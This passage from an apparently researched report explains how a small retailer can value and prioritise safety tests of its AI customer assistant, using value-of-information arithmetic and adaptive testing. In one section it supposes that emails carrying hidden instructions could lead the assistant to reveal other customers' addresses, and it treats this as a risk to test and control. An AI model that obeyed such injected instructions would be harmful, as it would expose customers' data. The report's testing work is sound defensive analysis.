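Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them closes the gaps in the scale, and a one-point disagreement about a rating always changes the total by one point, but many more risks tie. The two exponential formulas remove most of the ties, but they stretch the range so far that Ciani and colleagues find the results very difficult to interpret. Taking the logarithm of the product compresses the range but doesn't change the ranking. Ciani and colleagues conclude that no version solves all the problems without creating new ones, and that the classical RPN, which multiplies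 the ratings, is still suitable in many real cases.

In the last two columns, A ranks first under one formula, A and B tie under another, and B ranks first under the other three, all from the same ratings. We can't tell from the ratings alone which is right.

Adding the ratings makes sense in one case, when each extra point means that a quantity grows by the same factor, such as ten. The ratings are then logarithms, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes the sum for factors that a team can measure on a logarithmic scale. But a team that can build such a scale already has rough probabilities and estimates of harm.

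Fuzzy methods let experts rate risks in words. A severity might count as partly "moderate" and partly "high", and a set of if-then rules turns the words into a priority. This allows vague judgements and lets the team give severity more weight than detection. But Ciani and colleagues note that a complete set can contain hundreds of rules, which no expert can realistically supply, and that writing them is highly subjective.

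Maisano and colleagues go further and drop the ratings. Each expert ranks the failures separately on severity, occurrence and detection, leaving out any they don't know. A statistical model then converts the rankings into distances between failures. Broadly, two failures are far apart if nearly all the experts put them in the same order, and close together if the experts split. The results are on a ratio scale, so multiplying them is legitimate, and their margin of error shows how much the experts disagreed. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, had already proposed a way to set priorities without turning verbal ratings into arbitrary numbers. But the retailer's three-person team would provide little data for a model like Maisano's, and its output would measure their opinions rather than losses in dollars.

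### Keeping the discussion and ignoring the number

Some defenders of FMEA argue that the score matters less than the conversation that produces it. Even Wheeler partly agrees. In a reply to readers of his column, he wrote that he never uses FMEA, but that before production starts, when there are no data, it can reveal something the team has overlooked and "beats the alternative of doing nothing". Shebl and colleagues also found that it helped people from different professions understand a process together. The steps their teams mapped matched what a researcher saw on the wards.

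A team that ignores the RPN avoids the bad arithmetic, but it still has to choose what to work on first. It may also miss important failures, as both antibiotic teams did. The discussion is expensive too. Westgard quotes an estimate, based on published hospital studies, of eight 90-minute meetings with eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. At the retailer's $40 an hour, that is $3,840, nearly the top of the range for a proper test. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), staff in children's and adolescents' hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight, dropping seven because the participants had no time. Three people at a small shop could finish much faster, particularly if they skipped the scoring.

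### Using real probabilities and costs

Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems with ratings and grids and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Rozell's advice is more practical for a small organisation. When time is short, he suggests either a very simple estimate that uses real numbers for the few most important factors, or expert judgement that is openly presented as such.

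Removing the ratings completely takes some care. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability, which is sound, but then divides by 11 minus the detection rating. Before the retailer adds the approval step, the detection rating is 10, so the divisor is 1 and the expected loss is $6,000. Afterwards the rating is 9, so the divisor is 2 and the expected loss is $3,000 instead of the owner's $1,200. Replacing the division with multiplication by the share of losses that still gets through, here 0.2, removes the last rating and gives $1,200.

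If the owner uses probabilities and dollars throughout, the arithmetic is valid, ties are rare, and the data leak that scored 100 ranks above the refunds that scored 240. The owner can also compare each loss with the cost of preventing it. The inputs may still be poor guesses, and two owners could disagree about them as widely as the two antibiotic teams did. But they could check their guesses. For example, they can eventually use the refund log to find out whether wrongful refunds happen in one conversation in a hundred or one in a thousand, whereas no record can show whether a severity should have been a 4 or a 5.

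Even with better numbers, working down the list from the top can fail to give the best set of measures when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated (Cox, 2009, *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*).

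## How can the value of a test be calculated?

To decide whether a test is worth paying for, the owner has to work out what the business would do with the result, what it would do without one, and how much better off the result would leave the business, as well as the expected loss from the risk.

The method for this calculation comes partly from a statistics course at Harvard Business School. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that when the school's only statistician retired, it gave his course to Robert Schlaifer, a scholar of classical Greek who had never studied statistics. Schlaifer read the standard works, decided they were wrong, and began teaching managers to study uncertainty together with the decisions that depended on it. Raiffa tutored him in mathematics, and in 1961 they published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*.

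Raiffa taught the subject as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an action and finally learns the truth. The retailer might run 100 test conversations, count four failures, add an approval step, and find out over the next year what the assistant really does. To value the experiment in advance, the decision-maker works backwards, finding the best action for each possible result and then averaging over the results. Averaging requires a probability for each result, and therefore a prior. Many statisticians of the time refused to use priors based on judgement, so they could not do the calculation.

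In 1966 Ronald Howard of Stanford gave the classic example of this idea. A construction company is about to bid for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The company should pay the clairvoyant no more than the extra profit it expects to make by adjusting its own bid. If it would bid the same amount whatever it learned, it should pay nothing.

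*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies the principle to air pollution. A government will adopt a policy only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, so the government does not adopt it. Learning that the true figure is 300 would have no value, because the decision would stay the same. If the true figure is 700, learning it would lead the government to adopt the policy, a gain of 200 strokes prevented each year beyond the number that justifies the cost. The value of learning the truth is the average gain over every plausible true figure, including those where the gain is zero.

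### A model with one flaw and one control

The simplest model of a safety test treats a flaw as either present or absent. It needs four numbers:

- *p*, the prior probability that the flaw is present
- *L*, the loss the flaw causes in a year if it is present and nobody deals with it
- *c*, the yearly cost of a control that removes the whole loss
- *s*, the test's sensitivity, or its chance of finding a flaw that is there

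The model also assumes that the test never raises a false alarm and that the control costs less than the loss it prevents (*c* < *L*).

Without a test, the owner can do nothing and expect to lose *pL*, or buy the control for *c*. The sensible choice is the cheaper one:

Cost without a test = min(*pL*, *c*)

With a test, there are two possible results. The test finds the flaw with probability *ps*. The owner then knows the flaw is there and buys the control, which adds *psc* to the expected cost. Otherwise the test comes back clean, which has probability 1 − *ps*, and the owner has to choose again. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the flaw was there and the test missed it. That has probability *p*(1 − *s*), so doing nothing adds *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Buying the control despite the clean result adds (1 − *ps*)*c*. The owner again takes the cheaper option:

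Cost with a test = *psc* + min(*p*(1 − *s*)*L*, (1 − *ps*)*c*)

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the first cost minus the second. It is the value of one particular imperfect test. Subtracting what the test costs from the EVSI gives the test's net value.

A perfect test has a sensitivity of 1, which reduces the cost with a test to *pc*, because the owner buys the control only when the flaw is there. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore:

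EVPI = min(*pL*, *c*) − *pc*

No test of this flaw can be worth more than the EVPI, and the owner can calculate the EVPI without knowing anything about the test, so it is a quick way to reject expensive proposals. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an example with invented figures, in which a company considers a $200,000 live trial of an agent that issues refunds on its own. The EVPI is $88,629, so the trial would cost more than twice what perfect knowledge could be worth.

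### Two of the retailer's risks

The retailer's owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant misstates the policy often enough to matter, which would cost $50,000 a year in mistaken promises the retailer has to honour and customers it loses. Having an employee handle all policy questions would prevent these losses and cost $8,000 a year. A test would have a sensitivity of 80%.

The expected loss is 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000, so without a test the owner should buy the control for $8,000. With a test, the costs are:

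- The test finds the flaw with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the owner buys the control. This adds 0.24 × $8,000 = $1,920.
- The test comes back clean with probability 0.76. Doing nothing then adds 0.3 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $3,000, while buying the control would add 0.76 × $8,000 = $6,080. The owner does nothing.

The total is $4,920, so the EVSI is $8,000 − $4,920 = $3,080. If the test costs $1,000, its net value is $2,080. The EVPI is $8,000 − 0.3 × $8,000 = $5,600.

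This test is worth running because it will probably save the owner from buying an unnecessary control. Three times out of four, the test finds no flaw and the owner keeps the $8,000. The drawback is a 6% chance of going without the control when the flaw is there.

Refunds outside policy look far worse. The owner's earlier estimate of 20% covered only one failure mode, an assistant that gives in to pressure for a late refund. The category also includes refunding the same order twice, refunding excluded items, and refunding too much. The owner is 90% sure that at least one of these is a serious problem and puts the combined loss at $100,000 a year. But the control costs only $2,000 a year, because a few rules in the payment software can check the date, item and amount of every refund.

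| | Wrong answers about policy | Refunds outside policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flaw | 30% | 90% |
| Loss if it is present | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost of the control | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost without a test | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost with a test of 80% sensitivity | $4,920 | $2,000 |
| EVPI | $5,600 | $200 |
| EVSI | $3,080 | $0 |

If the refund test finds a flaw, the owner buys the control. If it finds nothing, there is still a 64% chance of a flaw, because the owner was already so sure there was one and the test misses one flaw in five. The expected loss is then about $64,000, so the owner still buys the $2,000 control. Since both results lead to the same purchase, the test is worth nothing. Finding nothing would justify skipping the control only if the test's sensitivity were above 99.7%, and even a perfect test would be worth only $200.

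The retailer does better to buy the refund control at once and spend its testing budget on the wrong-answers category. If it ranked the categories by expected loss, it would test refunds first, because their expected loss is six times as high.

### When the owner is sure enough to skip the test

With the loss, control and sensitivity from the wrong-answers example, the EVSI is highest when the prior is 16%. There the expected loss equals the cost of the control, so the owner has no reason to prefer either option, and the test is worth $5,376. At a prior of 5% it is worth $1,680. Above about 49% it is worth nothing, because the owner would buy the control even after a clean result. In general, the upper limit is:

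*p* = *c* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*L*)

For the refunds category the limit is about 9%, a tenth of the owner's actual prior.

Doctors use the same limits to decide whether to test a patient or start treatment without testing. Here, the disease corresponds to the flaw and the treatment to the control. In *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017) discuss HIV-positive patients in Uganda who probably had a 17% chance of tuberculosis after a negative smear test. They used a figure from Rwanda, where treatment was worthwhile above a probability of 12%. Xpert, a molecular test, misses 39% of cases in such patients, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have tuberculosis. They estimated that the test stops being useful once the probability of disease before testing reaches about 28%.

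A patient with a 17% probability of disease is already above the treatment threshold, but Xpert is still useful because a negative result lowers the probability to about 7%, which is low enough to withhold treatment. For a patient at 40%, a negative result lowers it only to about 21%, so the doctor should treat whatever the result. Of 90 patients who started treatment in the Ugandan study, 50 had no Xpert test and 22 had a negative one. Treatment may still have been the right decision for those with the clearest symptoms.

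People don't naturally choose the thresholds the formula gives. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies. The calculated thresholds for treatment were probabilities of roughly 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. The doctors may have judged badly. They may also have cared about something the calculation left out, since clinicians seem to mind causing harm through needless treatment more than allowing the disease to do harm. A shop owner may similarly hate refusing an honest customer. If so, the owner should put a price on that and include it in the cost of the control. Otherwise the formula will keep giving thresholds the owner won't follow.

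### False alarms

A test can also report a flaw that isn't there, perhaps because the model that judges the answers has misread the returns policy. If this happens with probability *f* when the flaw is absent, the owner faces a real choice after an alarm too:

Cost with a test = min(*psL*, [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]*c*) + min(*p*(1 − *s*)*L*, [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]*c*)

The first part covers what happens after an alarm, and the second covers what happens after a clean result. In the wrong-answers example, a false-alarm rate of 10% means a 7% chance of buying the $8,000 control unnecessarily. This costs $560 on average and lowers the EVSI from $3,080 to $2,520. At a false-alarm rate of 55%, the test would be worth nothing. An employee can catch most false alarms for a few hours' pay by reading the failed conversations before the owner buys anything.

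A test can be useful even if it is deliberately easy to fail. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, describe HonestCyberEval, which measures whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gives the model the piece of code that contains the weakness. A model that can't exploit the weakness even with this help is unlikely to do so in a real attack, but one that succeeds may still be harmless in practice. The test therefore has high sensitivity and many false alarms. The retailer could build something similar by scripting customers who are far more persistent than real ones. If the assistant resists them, the owner can be less concerned, but if it gives in, the owner needs a more realistic test before spending much.

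### Controls that only partly work

Few controls remove the whole loss. If a control removes only a share *e* of it, the rest is lost whatever the owner decides, so that part doesn't affect the comparison. The formulas still work if *eL* replaces *L*.

For the late refunds, the owner estimated a 20% chance of losing $30,000 a year and decided against an $8,000 approval step that would prevent $24,000 of that loss. A test with 90% sensitivity has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of finding the flaw and changing that decision, which would save $24,000 − $8,000 = $16,000. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is therefore 0.18 × $16,000 = $2,880. It would have been $3,960 if the owner had assumed that the approval step prevented the whole loss. The testing hours cost $2,000 to $4,000, so the net value ranges from a gain of $880 to a loss of $1,120, and the owner should look for a cheaper test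 or leave this one out.

A weaker control can also make a test more valuable. If the employee who handles policy questions prevented only 60% of the loss from wrong answers, the EVSI of that test would rise from $3,080 to $4,280. Without a test, the owner would still buy the control, but skipping it after the test missed a real problem would cost less.

A control's effectiveness may also change as the business grows. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the bad ones they check. They stop 85% of all bad refunds when there are 300 refunds a day, but only 31% when there are 1,644, because they can check little more than a third of them. The retailer's approval step could fail in the same way in December. Automatic checks don't have this limit, but they block some legitimate requests (594 a year in one of Srivastava's designs), and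 *c* should include the cost of those blocks.

### Delay

A result that arrives late has less time to be useful. *Background on Value of Information Analyses and Overview of Published Framework*, a presentation by Paoli for the US Environmental Protection Agency, compares two toxicity tests for a chemical that costs society $10 million a year. The quick test takes a year and leads to rules that cut the yearly cost to $5 million. The thorough test takes eight years and leads to rules that cut it to $4 million. Either way, the rules take another two years to implement. Over 20 years, the quick test saves $85 million and the thorough one $60 million.

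The cost of a delay depends on what the retailer does while waiting for the result. Postponing the launch by two weeks costs $3,000 in staff time that the assistant would have saved, which turns the $2,080 net value of the wrong-answers test into a loss of $920. The owner could instead launch on time with the control in place and remove it if the test comes back clean. The delay then costs only about $120, because any savings from removing the control start two weeks late. This works because most of the control's cost is an employee's time, which the owner can stop paying for. It wouldn't work for a control with a large set-up fee, and launching first is a bad idea if the harm could close the shop before the result arrives.

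The value of a test also depends on how long its result holds. The figures so far assume a year. If the supplier replaces the model after six months and the old result no longer applies, the EVSI of the wrong-answers test falls by half to $1,540. If nothing relevant changes for two years, the EVSI is twice the one-year figure.

### Flaws that are a matter of degree

Every assistant gives some wrong answers, so asking how often it gives them can be more realistic than asking whether it has a flaw. The unknown is then a failure rate, and the prior has to cover every rate the owner considers possible.

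A beta distribution is a convenient way to write down such a prior. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like counts of imaginary past failures and successes, so the expected failure rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After a test of *n* conversations with *k* failures, the owner adds the real counts to the imaginary ones, and the expected rate becomes (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Suppose each wrong answer about policy costs the retailer $25 on average. With 40,000 conversations a year, a failure rate of 1% costs $10,000, and the $8,000 control is worth buying if the rate is above 0.8%. The owner starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, which gives an expected rate of 1%, so without a test the owner would buy the control. If 100 test conversations produce no failures, the expected rate falls to 1 / 200 = 0.5% and the expected loss to $5,000, so the owner skips the control and saves $3,000. With one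 failure, the expected rate stays at 1% and the owner still buys the control. Under this prior, the chance of seeing no failures is 99 / 199, or about 50%, so the EVSI is about $1,490.

| Test conversations | Most failures at which the owner would drop the control | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | None would be few enough | $0 |
| 50 | 0 | $890 |
| 100 | 0 | $1,490 |
| 200 | 1 | $1,840 |
| 400 | 2 | $2,080 |
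| Perfect knowledge of the rate | | $2,480 |

A test of 25 conversations or fewer can't bring the expected rate below 0.8%, even if it finds no problems, so testing 20 may reassure the owner but can't justify a different decision. The first 100 conversations are worth $1,490, and the next 100 add only $350. If each conversation costs $10 to write, run and mark, a test of 100 has a net value of about $490, while a test of 200 costs more than it is worth.

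Real decisions usually have several unknowns, such as the failure rate, the cost of each failure and the effect of the control. Jackson and colleagues show how to handle these by simulation. A computer draws possible values for the unknowns from the prior, simulates the test data those values would produce, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how well the owner would do by acting on the data. Their free software automates most of these steps. It can also estimate the value of learning just one of the unknowns. Sometimes the best one to investigate is the cost of a failure, which the retailer could look up in its accounts without testing the assistant.

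### Other reasons to test

A test that can't change the decision to buy a control may still be worth running for another purpose. Decroo and colleagues make this exception for Xpert, which also detects resistance to rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug. A doctor who has already decided to treat may still order the test to learn whether the drug will work. Similarly, the retailer's refund test might show that nearly all wrongful refunds involve sale items. The owner, who was going to add rules to the payment software anyway, would then know which rule to write first.

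Checking that a control works can be worth much more than testing for the original weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the refund rules are set up incorrectly and block nothing, in which case the expected loss of $90,000 a year would continue. If a check would reveal the mistake nine times out of ten and the repair costs $200, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × ($90,000 − $200), or about $8,080. Even if somebody would have noticed the mistake after a month, the check is worth about $660, and it takes perhaps an hour to request a few refunds that the rules should block. Srivastava does not count a control as reducing losses until someone has planted bad requests in the live system and counted how many it stopped.

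An insurer, a payment company or a large customer may ask for test results before deciding whether to deal with the retailer. If a good result would win a contract, the owner can count the contract's expected profit as part of the test's value. If the law requires a test, the retailer has to run it whatever its EVSI.

A company's own rules can give a test value in a similar way. Srivastava imagines a company that would gain $1.5 million by expanding its refund system, but whose policy blocks the expansion until there is enough evidence that its controls work. The company expects the controls to stop 70% of unsafe refunds. In this model, a test with 59 planted attempts has an EVSI of $364,648, and the EVPI is $1,139,964. But unsafe refunds would cost only $1,200,120 a year even if the controls stopped none of them, so expanding would be profitable whatever the test found. Without the policy,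 the test would be worth nothing, because the company could expand immediately and expect to gain $1.5 million minus 30% of $1,200,120, which is exactly the EVPI. The policy may still be sensible, for instance if it protects people whose losses don't show up in the company's accounts, but then the figures measure the value of satisfying the policy.

A test's value also depends on whether anyone could act on the result. Srivastava calculates an EVSI of $335,104 for a $140,000 pilot of a different refund system, but recommends redesigning the system first because the company's risk rules would forbid the planned expansion however well the pilot went.

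Regulators have a harder problem than the retailer. EU law requires them to weigh what an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes, and Mougan and colleagues, writing about the developers of the most advanced models, call this an open challenge. They argue that no single measure can capture how informative an evaluation is, because one evaluation may be more realistic and another more precise. The retailer can use a single number because it has a specific decision to make and mostly its own money at stake. The EVSI includes customers' losses, such as those from a data leak, only if the owner adds them to *L*.

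An owner can find one of these additional reasons for any test, so Srivastava requires the company to state its reason in advance. In one example, a refund agent runs in a $15,000 trial without moving any money. The trial can't show whether the agent saves money, so its EVSI on that question is zero. The stated reason for running it is to measure the agent's error rate before deciding whether to allow a live trial. The retailer can likewise write down, before paying for a test, which result would lead to which action.

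## How should a fixed budget be split between tests?

So far, the owner has judged each test on its own by comparing its EVSI with its cost. When there isn't enough money or staff time for every worthwhile test, the owner has to choose a combination. A test's value can then depend on which other tests the owner runs and how large each one is.

Ranking tests by value per dollar or per day and working down the list until the budget runs out doesn't always give the highest total value. Suppose an employee has 10 days for testing before the launch. One test takes six days and is worth $7,000. Two others take five days each and are worth $5,000 each. The six-day test ranks first, at about $1,170 a day compared with $1,000 for each of the others. But it leaves only four days, too few for either of the others, so the total is $7,000. Running the two five-day tests instead would give $10,000.

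This mistake matters less as the budget grows, because the rule never loses more than the value of the first test that doesn't fit. That is about 5% of the total when there is time for 20 tests of similar size and value, but it can be most of the total when there is time for only one or two. With a 10-day budget, for example, the rule would pick a one-day test worth $2,000 first, leaving too little time for a 10-day test worth $15,000.

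*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) found the same pattern in simulations of choosing which risks to reduce. Choosing by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98% to 100% of the best possible result at every budget except the smallest, which covered very few risks. Choosing by simple scores that ignore cost, such as probability times impact, achieved as little as 60%. Cox assumed that the risks were independent and that the measures to reduce them didn't affect each other, which favoured the simple scores.

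A small deployer has few enough candidate tests to compare every combination. Six tests give 64 combinations, including running none, and a spreadsheet can total the value and cost of each. If the business can keep whatever it doesn't spend, the owner should choose the affordable combination with the highest value minus cost.

### Tests that overlap

Adding up the values is right only if the tests don't overlap. Suppose two five-day tests are worth $5,000 each and a third is worth $4,000. The first two would both reveal the same fault, an assistant that relies on an out-of-date returns page. One uses returns questions sent by chat and the other uses questions sent by email. After the employee runs either one, the other would reveal nothing new, so the pair is worth $5,000, not $10,000. Either of them plus the third test is worth $9,000. A ranked list would still put the overlapping pair at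 the top, because it gives each test a fixed score.

This is a simple case of the problem with ranked lists that Cox described in 2009. Scoring systems for homeland security, environmental hazards and software vulnerabilities generally ignore correlations between the benefits of different measures, and he recommended choosing a portfolio of measures instead of ranking them individually.

Correlation between failures can matter even when the benefits add up. Suppose the retailer buys two filters, each with a 90% chance of preventing a separate $50,000 loss. On average they save $90,000, whether or not their failures are related. If both rely on the same software and always fail together, there is a 10% chance of losing the full $100,000. If they fail independently, the chance is 1%. An owner whose shop couldn't survive a $100,000 loss should prefer the independent pair, even though the two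 pairs would look the same if each filter were scored separately.

Most overlaps between tests are partial. The earlier test for wrong answers about policy had a sensitivity of 80% and an EVSI of $3,080. A second test with the same sensitivity adds nothing if it misses exactly the same flaws as the first. If the misses are independent, the two tests together have a sensitivity of 96%, and the second adds about $2,020. Two tests probably overlap heavily if the same person writes the questions for both, or if the same model marks both sets of answers and misreads the returns policy in the same way. The owner can allow for this by choosing one test, recalculating what each of the others would add, and then choosing the next.

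### Tests too small to matter

Tests can also be worth more together than separately. Even with the daily cap on refunds, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal other customers' addresses. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant follows such instructions often enough to matter, in which case the business would lose $60,000 a year. An employee could prevent the whole loss by checking every email before the assistant reads it, which would cost $10,000 a year.

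Without a test, the expected loss is $36,000, so the owner should buy the control. Finding the flaw wouldn't change that decision, so a test can save money only if a clean result leads the owner to skip the control. Skipping it makes sense if the remaining chance of a flaw is below $10,000 / $60,000, or about 17%. With 80% sensitivity, a clean result lowers the chance only to 23%. The EVSI is zero until sensitivity passes about 87%. It is $2,500 at 95% sensitivity and $4,000 for a perfect test. Two tests with 70% sensitivity are therefore each worth nothing alone, but if their misses are independent, they together have 91% sensitivity and are worth $1,300.

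The required sensitivity determines the minimum number of trials, where a trial is one run of a scripted conversation or email. If a flaw shows up in 5% of trials, *n* independent trials reveal it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Trials | Sensitivity | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | $0 |
| 39 | 86% | $0 |
| 40 | 87% | $140 |
| 59 | 95% | $2,550 |
| 80 | 98% | $3,500 |
| 100 | 99% | $3,820 |

The test is worth nothing to the owner with fewer than 40 trials, and it needs 59 to reach 95% sensitivity. The 41st trial adds about $190 in value. If the flaw showed up in only 1% of trials, the test would need at least 201 to be worth anything.

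In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of information adds nothing to the value of a decision. Whitmeyer (2024) gives the basic reason in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the decision-maker within the same range has no value. Here, buying the control is best whenever the chance of a flaw is above 17%, and the owner initially puts that chance at 60%.

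As a result, nobody buys small quantities of information, and demand can jump when the price changes slightly (Chade and Schlee, 2001, *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*). In the email example, the owner should run 98 trials if each costs $10 and 69 if each costs $45. At $46 each, the owner should run none, because no number of trials is worth the cost.

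They also show when the theorem fails. In one of their examples, a signal appears only if one of two possible states is true, so seeing it settles the question however rarely it appears. A failed trial also settles the question if the test never raises false alarms. This doesn't help with hidden instructions, because the owner would buy the control anyway. For late refunds, the owner's default is to launch without the approval step, and finding the flaw would save $16,000. With a 20% prior and a flaw that shows up in 5% of trials, the first trial is worth 0.2 × 0.05 × $16,000 = $160, the second is worth $152, and each later trial is worth less. So even a very short test can be worthwhile when the default is to launch without a control, but a test must reach a minimum size to justify removing one.

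The theorem also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the results are expected to shift the decision-maker's beliefs. Even a little information has value if the decision-maker can pick the best-designed source for each amount, but a small amount from the worst possible source is almost always worthless. For hidden instructions, asking the supplier whether its software removes invisible text from emails before the model sees them might be a better source than a few trials. Asking costs very little, and a credible yes could lower the owner's estimate enough to matter.

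### Concentrate or divide?

Each test needs a minimum number of trials to be useful, which affects how to divide trials between risks. Suppose the flaw behind wrong policy answers also shows up in 5% of trials. With the earlier figures (a 30% prior, a $50,000 loss and an $8,000 control), the test for that flaw becomes useful at 16 trials. The owner can compare the value of this test and the email test at different budgets.

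| Trials available | Best division | Value | Value if divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All on wrong answers | $4,630 | $2,100 |
| 80 | All on wrong answers | $5,390 | $4,130 |
| 100 | 42 on wrong answers, 58 on emails | $6,610 | $6,320 |

With 87 trials, the owner should use all of them on wrong answers, but with 88, the best division is 36 on wrong answers and 52 on emails. An equal division is nearly as good as the best one at 100 trials, but it loses more than half the value at 50 because 25 trials can't change the decision about emails.

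*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies a related problem, how to pick the best of several alternatives after a limited number of measurements. When many alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. A retailer with 100 trials to choose among 10 suppliers' models may therefore learn more that is useful by spending them all on four models than by running 10 on each. The paper also finds that returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough, so this advice applies mainly to small budgets.

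### Choosing each trial after seeing the last

The owner can test adaptively, using the results so far to choose the next test. The simplest version is to stop once the decision is clear. In a planned run of 59 emails, one genuine failure is enough to establish the flaw, so the employee can stop there. If the flaw is present, the employee will run about 19 trials on average. Given the 60% prior, the overall average is 35 trials instead of 59, and the owner makes the same decision in every case.

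With many scenarios, the tester also has to decide which one to run next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might be better. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes this choice with random draws. A tester looking for serious failures could use it as follows:

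1. Give each scenario an impact score and a beta distribution for its failure rate. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible.
2. Draw one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply each draw by the scenario's impact score.
4. Run the scenario with the highest product.
5. Add 1 to that scenario's *a* if it failed, or to its *b* if it passed.
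6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Partway through testing, the retailer's numbers might look like this:

| Scenario | Impact | Results so far | *a*, *b* | Random draw | Impact × draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund | 5 | 3 failures in 4 | 4, 2 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Change of delivery address | 4 | None | 1, 1 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Order lookup | 1 | 0 failures in 8 | 1, 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

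The next trial goes to the change of address, although late refunds have the worse record. Nobody has tested the change of address yet, so its distribution is wide and sometimes produces a high draw. If its trials keep passing, high draws become rarer and more trials go to other cases. The method therefore explores a lot at the start and less as evidence builds up, without anyone setting a schedule.

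### A replay of 824 airline trials

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, September 2026) tested this method on 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench. In each scenario, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o dealt with a simulated customer, also played by GPT-4o, who wanted, for example, to change a flight or cancel a booking. There were 824 recorded trials, between 6 and 17 for each scenario.

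Maji and Ghose Chowdhury scored each scenario's impact by fixed rules. An irreversible action scored 5, a change that involved payment or needed confirmation scored 4, any other change scored 3, and a request for information scored 1. The aim was to collect as many impact points as possible from failed trials. Each testing method picked scenarios one at a time and received the next recorded result. They repeated this 30 times, with the records in a different order each time, and compared each method with an oracle, an imaginary tester who knew every result in advance.

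The full method improves on the basic version by using what is known about a scenario before anyone runs it. It describes each scenario by 17 features, such as whether it involves payment or several flights. After every trial, a statistical model uses all the results so far to predict the failure rate of every scenario, including untested ones. Each prediction counts as much as two real trials. If the model predicts a 70% failure rate for an untested scenario, that scenario starts with *a* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.6 instead of 1 and 1.

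| Method | Share of the oracle's impact points with 50 trials | With 100 | With 300 | With 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario in turn | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without features | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

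With 50 trials, the full method collected about three and a half times as many points as uniform testing. One reason is that uniform testing spent 34% of its budget on the 24 scenarios, out of 70, that never failed in any recorded trial, while the full method spent 3% on them.

The result for the simpler rule, which an employee could follow with a spreadsheet, may be more useful to a small deployer. Nine times out of ten, the rule ran the scenario that scored highest when impact was multiplied by observed failure rate, counting untested scenarios as certain to fail. Otherwise it picked at random. It reached 82.1% with 50 trials, and at 100 trials it was slightly ahead of the full method, though the difference could be chance. Thompson sampling clearly beat it only at 300 and 500 trials.

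The headline figures need careful reading because the score counts repeated failures. Once a method has found an irreversible action that fails every time, it earns another five points with each repeat, although the airline learns little from the tenth failure that it didn't learn from the second. Uniform testing ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its roughly 22 failures each came from a different scenario, while the full method's roughly 44 may have come from far fewer scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied or informative ones. A retailer could deal with this by retiring a scenario after one or two confirmed failures and retesting it only after someone has fixed the problem.

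The impact scores are also ordinal, so multiplying them by failure rates has the same weakness as the RPN. Replacing the scores with estimated dollar losses would fix this without changing any other step.

The results also come from one kind of business and from replayed records. GPT-4o is an old model, and it failed more than 40% of the trials. If an assistant fails only 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that the first 50 trials contain no failures. An adaptive method would then have little to adapt to, and the impact scores would largely determine what it tested.

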